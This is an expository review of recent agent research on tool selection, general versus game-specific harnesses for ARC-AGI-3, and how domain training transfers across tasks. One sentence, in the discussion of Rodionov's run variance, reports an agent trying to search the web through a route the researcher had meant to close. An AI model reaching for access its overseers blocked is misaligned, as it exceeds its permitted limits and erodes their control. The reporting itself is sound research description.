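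With Claude Sonnet 4 as its backbone model, the agent completed 34.4% of tasks on SWE-Bench Multimodal (fixing bugs in web software), 51.2% on GAIA (research questions), and 33.1% on The Agent Company (a simulated workplace). The paper's abstract reports gains of 9.1, 1.3 and 9.1 percentage points over the best earlier published results. The gain on The Agent Company is uncertain because the results section gives it as 6.9 points over the strongest competitor. Some of the improvement probably came from the backbone model, which was new at the time. Still, the same agent matched or beat specialists on all three benchmarks, while most of those specialists could attempt only one.

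The specialists' main problem was missing abilities. Several systems built for GAIA could run Python programs but couldn't edit an existing file, which made them poorly suited to fixing bugs. Others could write code but couldn't use a website. Adding one missing general tool can let an agent attempt thousands more tasks, while a tool for one airline's refunds adds only a few.

Both results can hold because an agent with few tools can still do a wide range of tasks. A command line, for example, needs only one short description and lets the agent do anything a program can do. Five general tools with 400-token descriptions take 2,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for the 200 narrow tools in the earlier example. The general tools also overlap less, so choosing between them is easier. Soni and colleagues' harness also limits other uses of context by keeping only the most recent web pages in full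 and replacing older ones with a placeholder.

General tools have limits. An airline will not want to give an agent a command line with access to its whole reservation database when a dedicated refund tool can refuse any request that breaks the rules. An agent also needs a way to reach each private service it uses, so an office assistant connected to thirty services may need many narrow tools, however good it is at programming. Nobody has shown how OpenHands-Versa would perform with a few hundred narrow tools added, so the two studies don't measure how much a small set of tools improves performance.

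### Deciding which tools to remove

If an agent has too many tools, one remedy is to remove those that don't help. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a measure for this, the marginal utility of a tool call:

Δ = chance of success after the call − chance of success before it

A call is useful if Δ is above zero. A run's tool efficiency is the proportion of its calls that are useful. Estimating the chances directly would require many runs from each point, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether each call had helped.

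The researchers tested the idea on 25 tasks that involved finding and fixing software faults. Besides its usual programming tools, the agent could consult error logs, the developers' chat and a ticket tracker. The judge rated 52 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 calls to the logs as useful, but only 7 of its 49 calls to the chat and 23 of its 76 calls to the tracker. The researchers then removed some of these services.

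| Services available | GPT-5.3-Codex: tasks solved | Calls to services | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tasks solved | Calls to services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs, chat and tracker | 8 of 25 | 204 | 9 of 25 | 104 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 87 | 9 of 25 | 43 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 0 | 5 of 25 | 0 |

Removing the chat and the tracker more than halved the number of calls without reducing the number of tasks solved. Removing the logs as well seems to have reduced the number solved, though a difference of three or four tasks out of 25 could be partly luck. With these newer models, the unhelpful tools mostly led to wasted calls, and there is no sign of the large drops in accuracy that some models had on General AgentBench. But this test had only two extra services, far fewer than in a pool of tools covering several domains.

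The measure is a flawed guide to removing tools because it subtracts a tool's unhelpful calls from its helpful ones and ignores how much each call helped. If nine calls to a tool were unhelpful and the tenth solved the whole task, the tool would score −8 and look like a good candidate for removal. Removing a tool permanently also makes sense only for an agent with a narrow job. The developers' chat was little use for fixing faults, but an agent would need it to answer questions about what the team had agreed.

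### Choosing tools for each request

A general agent therefore needs to choose its tools separately for each request. Usually, a search program or another model ranks the tools by how relevant their descriptions seem, and the harness shows the agent only the top few. The ranking doesn't determine how many "a few" should be. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, treat this as a problem of when to stop. They score a shortlist by its payoff:

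payoff = (1 if the list includes every tool the task needs, otherwise 0) − λ × total cost of the tools

Here λ is the weight the user puts on cost. Suppose each of seven tools costs 1, λ is 0.12, and a task needs the first and third tools in the ranking. A list with only the first tool has a payoff of −0.12, because it lacks a tool the task needs but its cost still counts. Two tools give −0.24, three give the highest payoff, 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and all seven give 0.16. A rule based only on the effect of adding the next tool would never reach three, because adding the second tool lowers the payoff.

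Feng and colleagues' method compares stopping now with the best result from any longer list. The tools a new task needs aren't known in advance, so the method is trained on past tasks where the answer is known. Training gives more weight to mistakes that lose more payoff. The method also accounts for each tool's price, because relevance alone can be misleading when prices differ. A tool that adds 0.3 to the expected value of a task and costs 1 may be a better choice than one that adds 0.6 and costs 10.

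On 67 customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, the learned rule's average payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.300 for the best fixed number of tools. A simple rule that kept every tool above a certain relevance score reached 0.376, so much of the benefit came from letting the number of tools vary between tasks, which a simple rule can do. The learned rule's advantage over simple ones was clearer when costs mattered more and differed between tools.

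The researchers also ran the agent live, showing it an average of 4.4 of the seven information-gathering tools. It succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when shown all seven. That difference could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that showing the agent 37% fewer tools did not detectably reduce its success rate.

Leaving out a needed tool is much worse than including a spare one. The agent succeeded on 67% of tasks when it had exactly the tools it needed, but on only 24% when one of them was removed. If these figures were exact, a shortlist would beat giving the agent every tool only if it left out a needed tool on fewer than about one task in five. For a stronger model that loses just two points from seeing every tool, the limit would be about one task in twenty. Shortlisting may therefore become riskier as models get better at ignoring irrelevant tools, although it would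 still save money.

The method also needs past tasks with known tool requirements, and a live test with seven candidates is weak evidence of how well it would choose among hundreds. An agent could reduce the risk by starting with a shortlist and searching for more tools when it gets stuck. Feng and colleagues' method fixes the list before the agent starts work, so it doesn't allow this.

### Newer models with dozens of tools

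*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in July 2026 on 644 tasks from 354 narrow fields of consumer, business and office work. The agent had an average of 59 tools per task. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 58.5% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1% and GLM-5.2, whose weights are publicly available, 56.8%. A task usually counted as complete only if the agent met every item on a checklist, with ten items on average, so many failures were partial successes.

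The researchers classified the errors of one model, Claude Opus 4.7. Mistakes in planning and dividing up the task made up 36.7% of them, and violations of the task's constraints made up 16.5%. Another 31.0% were mostly failures to reflect on progress or cases of giving up too early. Errors in the tool calls themselves, such as badly formatted inputs, were a much smaller share. This suggests that recent models can operate dozens of tools fairly well, but it doesn't show that they choose the right ones, because picking an unsuitable tool can look like a planning error.

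OmniaBench gives each task a fixed set of tools suited to its field, so it can't measure the effect of a larger choice. It does show that a task with few tools can still be hard. Its scheduling and allocation problems come with about eight tools each, while its longest group of conversational tasks has about 65. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.3% on the scheduling and allocation problems and 53.4% on the conversational tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the scheduling and allocation problems, scoring 65.0% compared with 55.4% on the conversational tasks. For these models, the kind of reasoning a task requires seems to matter at least as much as the number of tools.

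### General agents that scored zero

Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) report much worse results for general agents on *AgentSLABench*, a benchmark that limits each agent's time, memory and other resources. They compared general agents with specialised ones on five core tasks. Three of the four general agents scored 100% on looking up facts, but all four scored 0% on product substitution, code generation, web shopping and travel planning, where the specialised agents scored between 66.7% and 100%.

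This more likely means that the general agents lacked the necessary equipment than that general agents are useless outside question answering, which would be hard to reconcile with the OmniaBench scores. The specialists had rules for substituting products, retrieval of programming documentation, and control logic written for their particular task. Madiraju and Madiraju say that the general agents invented calls because they didn't know the product catalogues or the correct form of the programming calls. One of the four methods, chain-of-thought, only prompts a model to reason step by step, which doesn't by itself allow it to buy anything from a website.

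The results on additional tasks also suggest a problem with the comparison. The travel-planning specialist succeeded on 41.7% of debugging tasks, while the general agents again scored 0%. The specialist probably had a working connection to the test environment, or some other basic ability, that the general agents lacked, because knowledge of flights and hotels can't explain its advantage in debugging.

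The numbers are also imprecise, because each agent ran with only three random seeds. On three of the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the specialist's success rate runs from 0% to 100%. The travel specialist's success rate is 100% in the abstract but 83.3% in the results table. A fairer test would give the general agents the same catalogues, documentation and working tool connections, and measure how much the specialists' built-in rules still add.

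## What an agent gains from a harness built for one environment

The AgentSLABench results don't show how much of the specialised agents' lead came from their control logic. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, came closer to testing control logic on its own. He had one general agent play a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, then ran the same games with an environment-specific harness that only organised the agent's work, without adding rules or solutions. The specialised harness raised the score in every configuration tested, though it added the fewest points in the strongest one.

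### The games and the score

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player acts by pressing one of a few buttons or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the buttons do or what counts as winning, so the player has to work this out by trying things. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

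Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps another 110 private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the benchmark, describes the private games as much harder than the public ones.

The score combines how much of a game the agent completes with how few actions it takes. For a completed level it is

level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

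where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is roughly the median for people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. In the average for a game, level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The final score is the average over all games, as a percentage.

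In a five-level game, the level weights add up to 15. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, so an agent can finish the game and still score lower than one that doesn't. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason, write programs and run them without lowering its score. That computation has to be measured separately.

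### One agent in four versions

Rodionov's agent is Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running in a workspace with a command line and Python. A small script starts Codex and resumes the conversation if it stops early, but doesn't help solve the task. Each environment supplies a written description of the task and accepts actions in a common format, so the same agent can play ARC-AGI-3, navigate the labyrinths of AGI Maze, and do the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench.

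He tested four versions:

- The baseline agent has an instruction to keep working until it has completed the task.
- The stop-and-report agent has an instruction to continue while it can proceed confidently. If anything makes it unsure, it should "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". "Me" is the script, which doesn't read the report. It sends back a standard reminder to keep working towards the goal and to reread the description if necessary.
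- The scripted-reset agent is the stop-and-report agent with one addition. When an attempt at a level ends in "game over", the agent has to report this, and the script restarts the level.
- The specialised agent comes from an earlier study by Rodionov. Its harness files the observations by level and attempt, restarts levels by script, requires the agent to keep a written account of how the game works, and sends a more structured series of prompts.

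The baseline and stop-and-report agents are general, because Rodionov used them unchanged in all three environments, while the other two are only for ARC-AGI-3. But the general agents could have adopted the specialised agents' procedures themselves, because the description of the games already explained levels and attempts and advised restarting only after a game over, and the prompt let the agent reorganise its files as it liked. Like a human-written skill, the specialised harness supplies a procedure that the agent could have adopted on its own, except that a script carries out part of it.

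Even the general agents had some help from a description that a person wrote for these games. From it they learned that the first four buttons usually mean up, down, left and right, that the same moves always have the same result, and that animations are worth studying. On the official leaderboard, by contrast, the prompt at the benchmark's release told the model little more than that it was playing a game and should try to win.

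Rodionov ran each version with two OpenAI models at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The highest setting is max, followed by xhigh and high. The table shows the average scores on the 25 public games.

| Backbone model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted reset | Specialised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57% | 34.86% | 45.92% | 53.19% |
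| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.45% | 52.36% | 61.44% | 71.11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.81% | 77.33% | 84.59% | 92.24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.59% | 90.96% | 93.31% | 97.85% |

### Two readings of the gap

The specialised agent beat the stop-and-report agent in every row, but whether its advantage shrinks as models improve depends on the measure. The gap falls from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort. However, scores are capped at 100, so a harness can add fewer points to a stronger agent. As a share of the points the stop-and-report agent missed, the advantage grows from about 18 of 65 to 7 of 9.

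| Backbone model and effort | Gap in points | Share of the shortfall removed | Unfinished games out of 25, stop-and-report → specialised | Cost of specialised agent relative to stop-and-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 18.3 | 28% | 17.3 → 13.3 | 4.5 times |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 18.8 | 39% | 13.7 → 7.0 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 14.9 | 66% | 4.3 → 0.7 | 1.6 times |
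| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 6.9 | 76% | 1.3 → 0.5 | 1.5 times |

The points a harness adds and the share of the shortfall from 100 that it removes can both mislead. A harness that always removes half the shortfall adds 35 points to an agent that scores 30 but only 5 to an agent that scores 90, so in points it seems less useful to the better agent. A harness that always adds 5 points removes 7% of the first agent's shortfall and 50% of the second's, so by share it seems more useful to the better agent, even though both agents gain the same number of points.

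For a user who loses the same amount for every missing point, the points measure what the harness is worth. The share is a better measure of whether human-written procedures still fix the model's mistakes, and by that measure this harness became more effective as the models improved. For a user who only needs the games finished, the harness adds less than one finished game in 25 with the strongest configuration. At most 5 of the stop-and-report agent's 9 missing points in that configuration can come from unfinished games, so at least 4 must come from wasted moves.

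Each average comes from three runs of the 25 games, except for the specialised agent with Sol at max effort, which has two. Rodionov discarded its third run because the agent had tried to search the web through a route he had meant to close. In the strongest configuration, the stop-and-report agent's runs ranged from 87.3% to 93.2% and the specialised agent's from 97.5% to 98.2%. The share is 63% when calculated from the two agents' closest runs and 86% from their furthest apart. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 at high effort gives 24% to 31%. The ranges for GPT-5.5 and Sol don't overlap, so the rise in the share from one model to the other looks real for these games. Within each model, the ranges for the two effort settings overlap.

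### What a script adds to a rule the agent already has

The specialised harness differs from the general one in several ways, so its score doesn't show which differences matter. The scripted reset alone recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap, although the agent already had the rule about restarting in its description.

One possible reason is that the script applies the rule every time, while an agent in the middle of a puzzle may restart too early or forget to restart. Another is that the agent has to stop and report each failure before the next attempt, which gives it a chance to reconsider its approach. The restart rule may not be ideal, since, as Rodionov notes, an agent that recognised a hopeless position could save moves by restarting before the game is over.

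The extra work may also explain part of the gain. Rodionov measures cost in tokens weighted roughly by price, with one output token counting as much as six new input tokens or sixty repeated ones. In all four configurations, the versions that cost more also scored higher. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the scripted reset cost three times as much as stop-and-report, so its 11-point gain might come mainly from more reasoning. That explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, since at xhigh effort the scripted reset raised the score by 7 points and the cost by only 11%.

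An agent that does well can also cost more, because it reaches more levels and so has more to play. Rodionov didn't run the versions on equal budgets, and he says his results can't separate the effect of better use of information from that of additional reasoning. It would help to know how the stop-and-report agent would score if it could spend as much as the specialised one.

### The same agent in mazes and at the command line

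The instruction to stop and report raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score in all four configurations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so AGI Maze is a better test of whether it helps more widely. In AGI Maze, the agent gets the rules in advance and has to find a key, collect a treasure and leave the labyrinth in as few moves as possible. The instruction raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 in the other. Costs rose by 7% to 40%. Rodionov chose the scoring formula while analysing the results, but scores were still generally higher with the instruction under the alternative formulas he checked.

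On Terminal-Bench, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3, or at most about two of the 89 jobs. An instruction that takes almost no effort to write can therefore improve a general agent in some environments and make little difference in others. The general agent completed 84% to 87% of the Terminal-Bench jobs with GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no sign that it was poor outside games.

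AGI Maze also tested whether relevant experience helps. In half the comparisons, the agent first went through seven practice mazes with visible maps, in the same conversation as the scored maze. The table shows the effect on the stop-and-report agent's score.

| Backbone model and effort | Without practice | With practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 66.7% | 58.2% |
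| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Practice also lowered the baseline agent's scores with GPT-5.5 and with Sol at max effort. Including the practice mazes, the cost was 1.5 to 3.6 times as high. The record of seven finished mazes may distract a weaker model, much as a pool of irrelevant tools can, or the agent may carry over habits that suit a maze it can see. Rodionov doesn't establish the cause. A developer can't assume that more practice material in the context will make an agent better at the task.

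### Why ARC Prize restricts harnesses

The Foundation excludes from its official leaderboard systems prepared for particular games and systems prepared for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, whether through training on similar games or through a harness that contains strategies for them. It reasons that a score should reflect the model's intelligence, and that a good enough harness adds the intelligence of the people who wrote it. To show that a high score on the public games can be meaningless, the Foundation published a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Developers can report results from excluded systems on a separate community leaderboard, which the Foundation does not normally verify.

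Early tests gave the Foundation some grounds for this policy. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. With one of them, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that the models could perceive the games well enough and that a harness's gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. Two games are only an illustration, but they show how much the choice of games can affect a harness's apparent value.

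Rodionov's specialised harness would be ineligible for the official leaderboard under these rules. All his scores come from the public games, which may have been in the models' training data, although he hid the games' names from the agent. The private games are harder and have different rules. His results don't show whether the specialised agent's advantage would be smaller there, because its procedures happen to suit the public games, or larger, because the general agent would leave more room for improvement.

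### Dependence on a harness without tailoring to the games

A model can depend heavily on its harness even when nobody has adapted the harness to the task. In September 2026 the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, on the 55 semi-private games, which it keeps for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own context management. OpenAI's context management preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

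| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher-scoring run also cost less. Even at the lowest effort setting, Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter than it did with the Standard harness at the highest setting. Neither harness contains strategies for the games, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of tailoring a harness to them. The Provider Adapter does suit the model, however. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which they lose if a harness discards it.

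The Foundation reports both scores because the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a customer can get from one model with its normal equipment. Confusing the two leads to large errors. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

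OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol at max effort scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the Foundation's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

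Rodionov used the same model, effort setting and public games. His general stop-and-report agent scored 91.0% and his specialised agent 97.9%. The specialised agent scored 85 points higher than the official harness, but only 7 of those points separate it from the general agent. The rest come from features useful in many environments, such as memory, files and the ability to run programs, and from the description of the games. This comparison is rough because the two teams gave the model different instructions and may have set different limits on its moves. But the difference is so large that, for this model, good general equipment probably matters much more than a harness written for the games.

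### Whether stronger models will make specialised harnesses unnecessary

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes the system. Sutton's examples include chess, where programs based on massive search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Applied to agents, the argument would imply that writing a harness for one environment is wasted effort, because a later model will do as well without it.

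Rodionov's scores give this some support. At xhigh effort, the specialised harness raised GPT-5.5 from 52.4% to 71.1%. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol in the general agent raised the score to 77.3%, at about a quarter of the specialised agent's token cost. A developer who waited for the next model instead of specialising the harness would have got a higher score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov's earlier study that developed the specialised agent, also found that a better model or more reasoning often mattered more than which version of his harness was used. But every version in that study was specialised to some degree.

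However, the developer who switched to Sol and kept the specialised harness scored 92.2%. The harness was still useful, which is consistent with Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. He argues that such knowledge later starts to hold a system back. Rodionov's results show no sign of this, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In the meantime, a developer can judge a specialised harness like any other tool, by whether it will reach its break-even number before a better model replaces it.

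Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence for Sutton's view, since it leaves almost nothing for a specialised harness to add on those 55 games. But the model still needed a harness that preserved its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that model companies will build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. A harness can therefore seem unnecessary when the provider has started supplying it. General harnesses are compatible with Sutton's essay, which urges researchers to build in general methods of search and learning. A memory that works for any task is closer to those methods than to knowledge of one game.

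Stronger models could also make human-written harnesses unnecessary by writing their own. The Foundation saw signs of this when it gave Astra a place to run code. In one maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what it saw.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested the idea more systematically. They had nine combinations of model and effort each build three complete harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, with no human guidance on the design. Each model received its harness's results on five public games and could revise the harness twice. The researchers then tested every version on the other twenty public games.

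The harnesses that Astra wrote and revised scored between 92.6% and 97.6%. Those that Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote for themselves at xhigh effort averaged about 42% and 40%. Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati helped to develop and whose design people had steered, scored 100% on the same twenty games with Opus 5 at the same effort. Part of that difference may reflect better preparation for those games, because Tycho's developers had used all the public games when choosing between designs. Tycho also called the model about 600 times per game, compared with about 18 for the harnesses that Opus 5 wrote.

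Sol's result looks particularly poor beside that of Rodionov's general agent, which scored 77.3% on all 25 public games at the same effort without first writing a reusable harness. The instructions may explain some of the gap, because Lehmann and Vahdati asked the models to keep costs down. But the comparison suggests that a model can be better at playing a game directly than at writing software to use in games it hasn't seen.

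The models also did not reliably improve their own code. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games the models had seen results from, but by only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the other twenty. The models changed the code in all 54 revisions, even though they were free to leave a good version alone. Keeping whichever version did best on the five games would have raised the 2.8-point gain to 4.5. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of that rule only after seeing the results, but it is an obvious precaution that any developer could automate.

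Writing the harnesses was cheap compared with using them over many games. Building and revising one took about $50 in model fees on average, and playing with it cost roughly $7 to $10 a game. Revising a harness during play may work better than revising it beforehand. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear gains on ARC-AGI-3 from a system that can change its memory, skills and tools while it plays.

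For these games, the claim that stronger models make specialised harnesses unnecessary seems roughly right for Astra and premature for Sol and Opus 5. The claim is harder to extend to ordinary work. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A player can discover everything that matters in a game by playing it, and a failed attempt uses up only a few moves, but an agent that handles airline refunds can't safely learn the rules by trial and error.

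## How training for chosen domains affects the rest

A developer can train an agent's backbone model on simulated customers before it handles a real airline refund. Nobody can simulate every kind of work, so developers choose some target domains. This training changes the same weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) that the model uses for everything else. Training in one domain can therefore make a model better or worse in others.

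### Which domains developers choose

Developers tend to pick domains where customers will pay, practice material is plentiful, and a program can check the result. Programming meets all three conditions. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi gave its model about 90,000 programming tasks from real projects and scored the attempts by running tests. For web search, Xiaomi generated 150,000 questions by chaining facts together, so it knew the answers in advance. For general tool use, it had only 50,000 tasks and had to invent both the applications and the requests.

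Mathematics is a popular training domain even though few customers need competition problems solved. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to clear problems and answers that are easy to check, often a single number. A company's private systems are much harder for agents to practise on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulations are expensive to build and sometimes infeasible for proprietary domains.

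When no program can check the work, a model can grade it against a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek has the model in training grade its own work on such tasks. This needs few human labels, but the model may approve its own mistakes.

### Learning from checked attempts

The usual method for checkable tasks is reinforcement learning. One common version works as follows:

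1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A checker scores each attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others.

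If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore works only where the model already sometimes succeeds.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory in which their model almost never succeeded. They first had to train it on expert demonstrations using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token.

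### How training in one domain reaches another

Training in one domain helps in another when both use the same skill. A model that learns to check its sums in maths problems may also check them in an expense claim. But the training interferes when the two domains require conflicting changes to the same weights. For example, programming practice may reward an agent for continuing without asking questions, while a customer-service agent has to ask before it processes a return.

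A model can also forget a skill without any such conflict. Training on other tasks changes its weights, and if none of those tasks use the old skill, nothing in the training corrects changes that harm it. Xiaomi's report calls the combined result of conflict and forgetting a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one ability makes others worse.

Interference and forgetting look the same in a table of scores before and after training, but they need different remedies. Mixing in some practice from the old domain should fix forgetting, but it won't fix interference unless the model also learns to tell which situation it is in.

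### When mathematics training helped elsewhere

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 published models known for their mathematical reasoning. Most had not carried their gains over to other fields, and those trained with reinforcement learning generally did better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

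Researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same set of maths problems. The fine-tuned version learned to copy correct worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other was trained with reinforcement learning, and its only feedback was a reward for correct answers. The table shows some of the two versions' scores.

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
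| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The version trained with reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests in the study, but it gained only 0.8 points on following instructions and 10.9 on programming. The fine-tuned version got worse on seven of the twelve.

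Some of these gains probably aren't transfer from mathematics. The starting model had no training in answering users' questions, and its planning score rose from about 11 to at least 65 with every training method tried. A jump that large suggests the model was partly learning to give answers in the expected form. A finished commercial model has already learned this, so it would have less to gain.

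Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to how much each method changes the model. On maths questions, the model's internal representations shifted by 8.5 units with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with fine-tuning. But on the tests that needed little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the fine-tuned model lost over half its average score there and the one trained with reinforcement learning improved. Their second measure, the change in the model's output probabilities, fits the results better.

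### When agent training hurt elsewhere

Liu and colleagues found mostly losses. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model already trained to follow instructions, and four text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), SciWorld (laboratory work) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They trained the model in one environment at a time with reinforcement learning and tested it in all four. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over three repetitions.

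| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each model gained between 20 and 61 points in the environment it was trained in, while all twelve scores in other environments fell by between 2 and 8 points. These losses are small compared with the gains but large compared with some of the starting scores. For example, training on household chores cut success in the laboratory from 18% to 10%.

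That loss is surprising because the two environments involve similar actions, such as picking things up and opening containers. Training on Sokoban, which looks nothing like a laboratory, reduced performance in the laboratory environment less. Liu and colleagues think that training preserves other abilities better when the environment gives the agent more information to sift through and requires longer plans. With only four environments, many other explanations would fit the results equally well.

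They tested part of this idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw during training. In three comparisons from the same starting model, this raised the combined scores in other environments by 6%, 7% and 33%. However, eight of the nine individual scores were still below those of the starting model, so the added details mostly reduced the damage done by training.

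The two studies' results differ partly because their models started from different points and were trained on different tasks. A maths problem exercises step-by-step reasoning, which many tasks need, while a shopping simulator may mainly teach an agent how that simulator works. Liu and colleagues also found that letting the model reason in steps during training helped preserve its other abilities.

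The variety of training environments may also matter. Xiaomi reports that practice in about 120,000 programming environments also improved its model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) is less pessimistic than Liu and colleagues. It finds that agents' skills transfer only weakly to unfamiliar environments, but that training in several environments in sequence causes little forgetting and mixing them gives a better overall balance.

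### Training specialists and combining them

Developers can also avoid much of the conflict during training by giving each domain its own copy of the model. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained specialists from one base model in six fields:

- mathematics
- programming
- logical reasoning
- general agent tasks
- programming by agents
- web search by agents

The specialist models then generated example answers. DeepSeek trained the final model on these answers, then put it through a last round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek says the model performed "only marginally below" the specialists before that last round, and that the round eliminated the remaining difference.

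This approach has a weakness, which the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a Korean model, explains well. A model that learns from a specialist's answers never sees what to do after one of its own mistakes, because the specialist didn't make them. Xiaomi's method addresses this problem:

1. A model learns from examples in many domains. This model is the student.
2. Separate models train in one domain each and become the teachers.
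3. The student attempts a task in its own words, and the training program picks the teacher for that domain.
4. The program calculates how likely the teacher would have been to choose each token that the student wrote.
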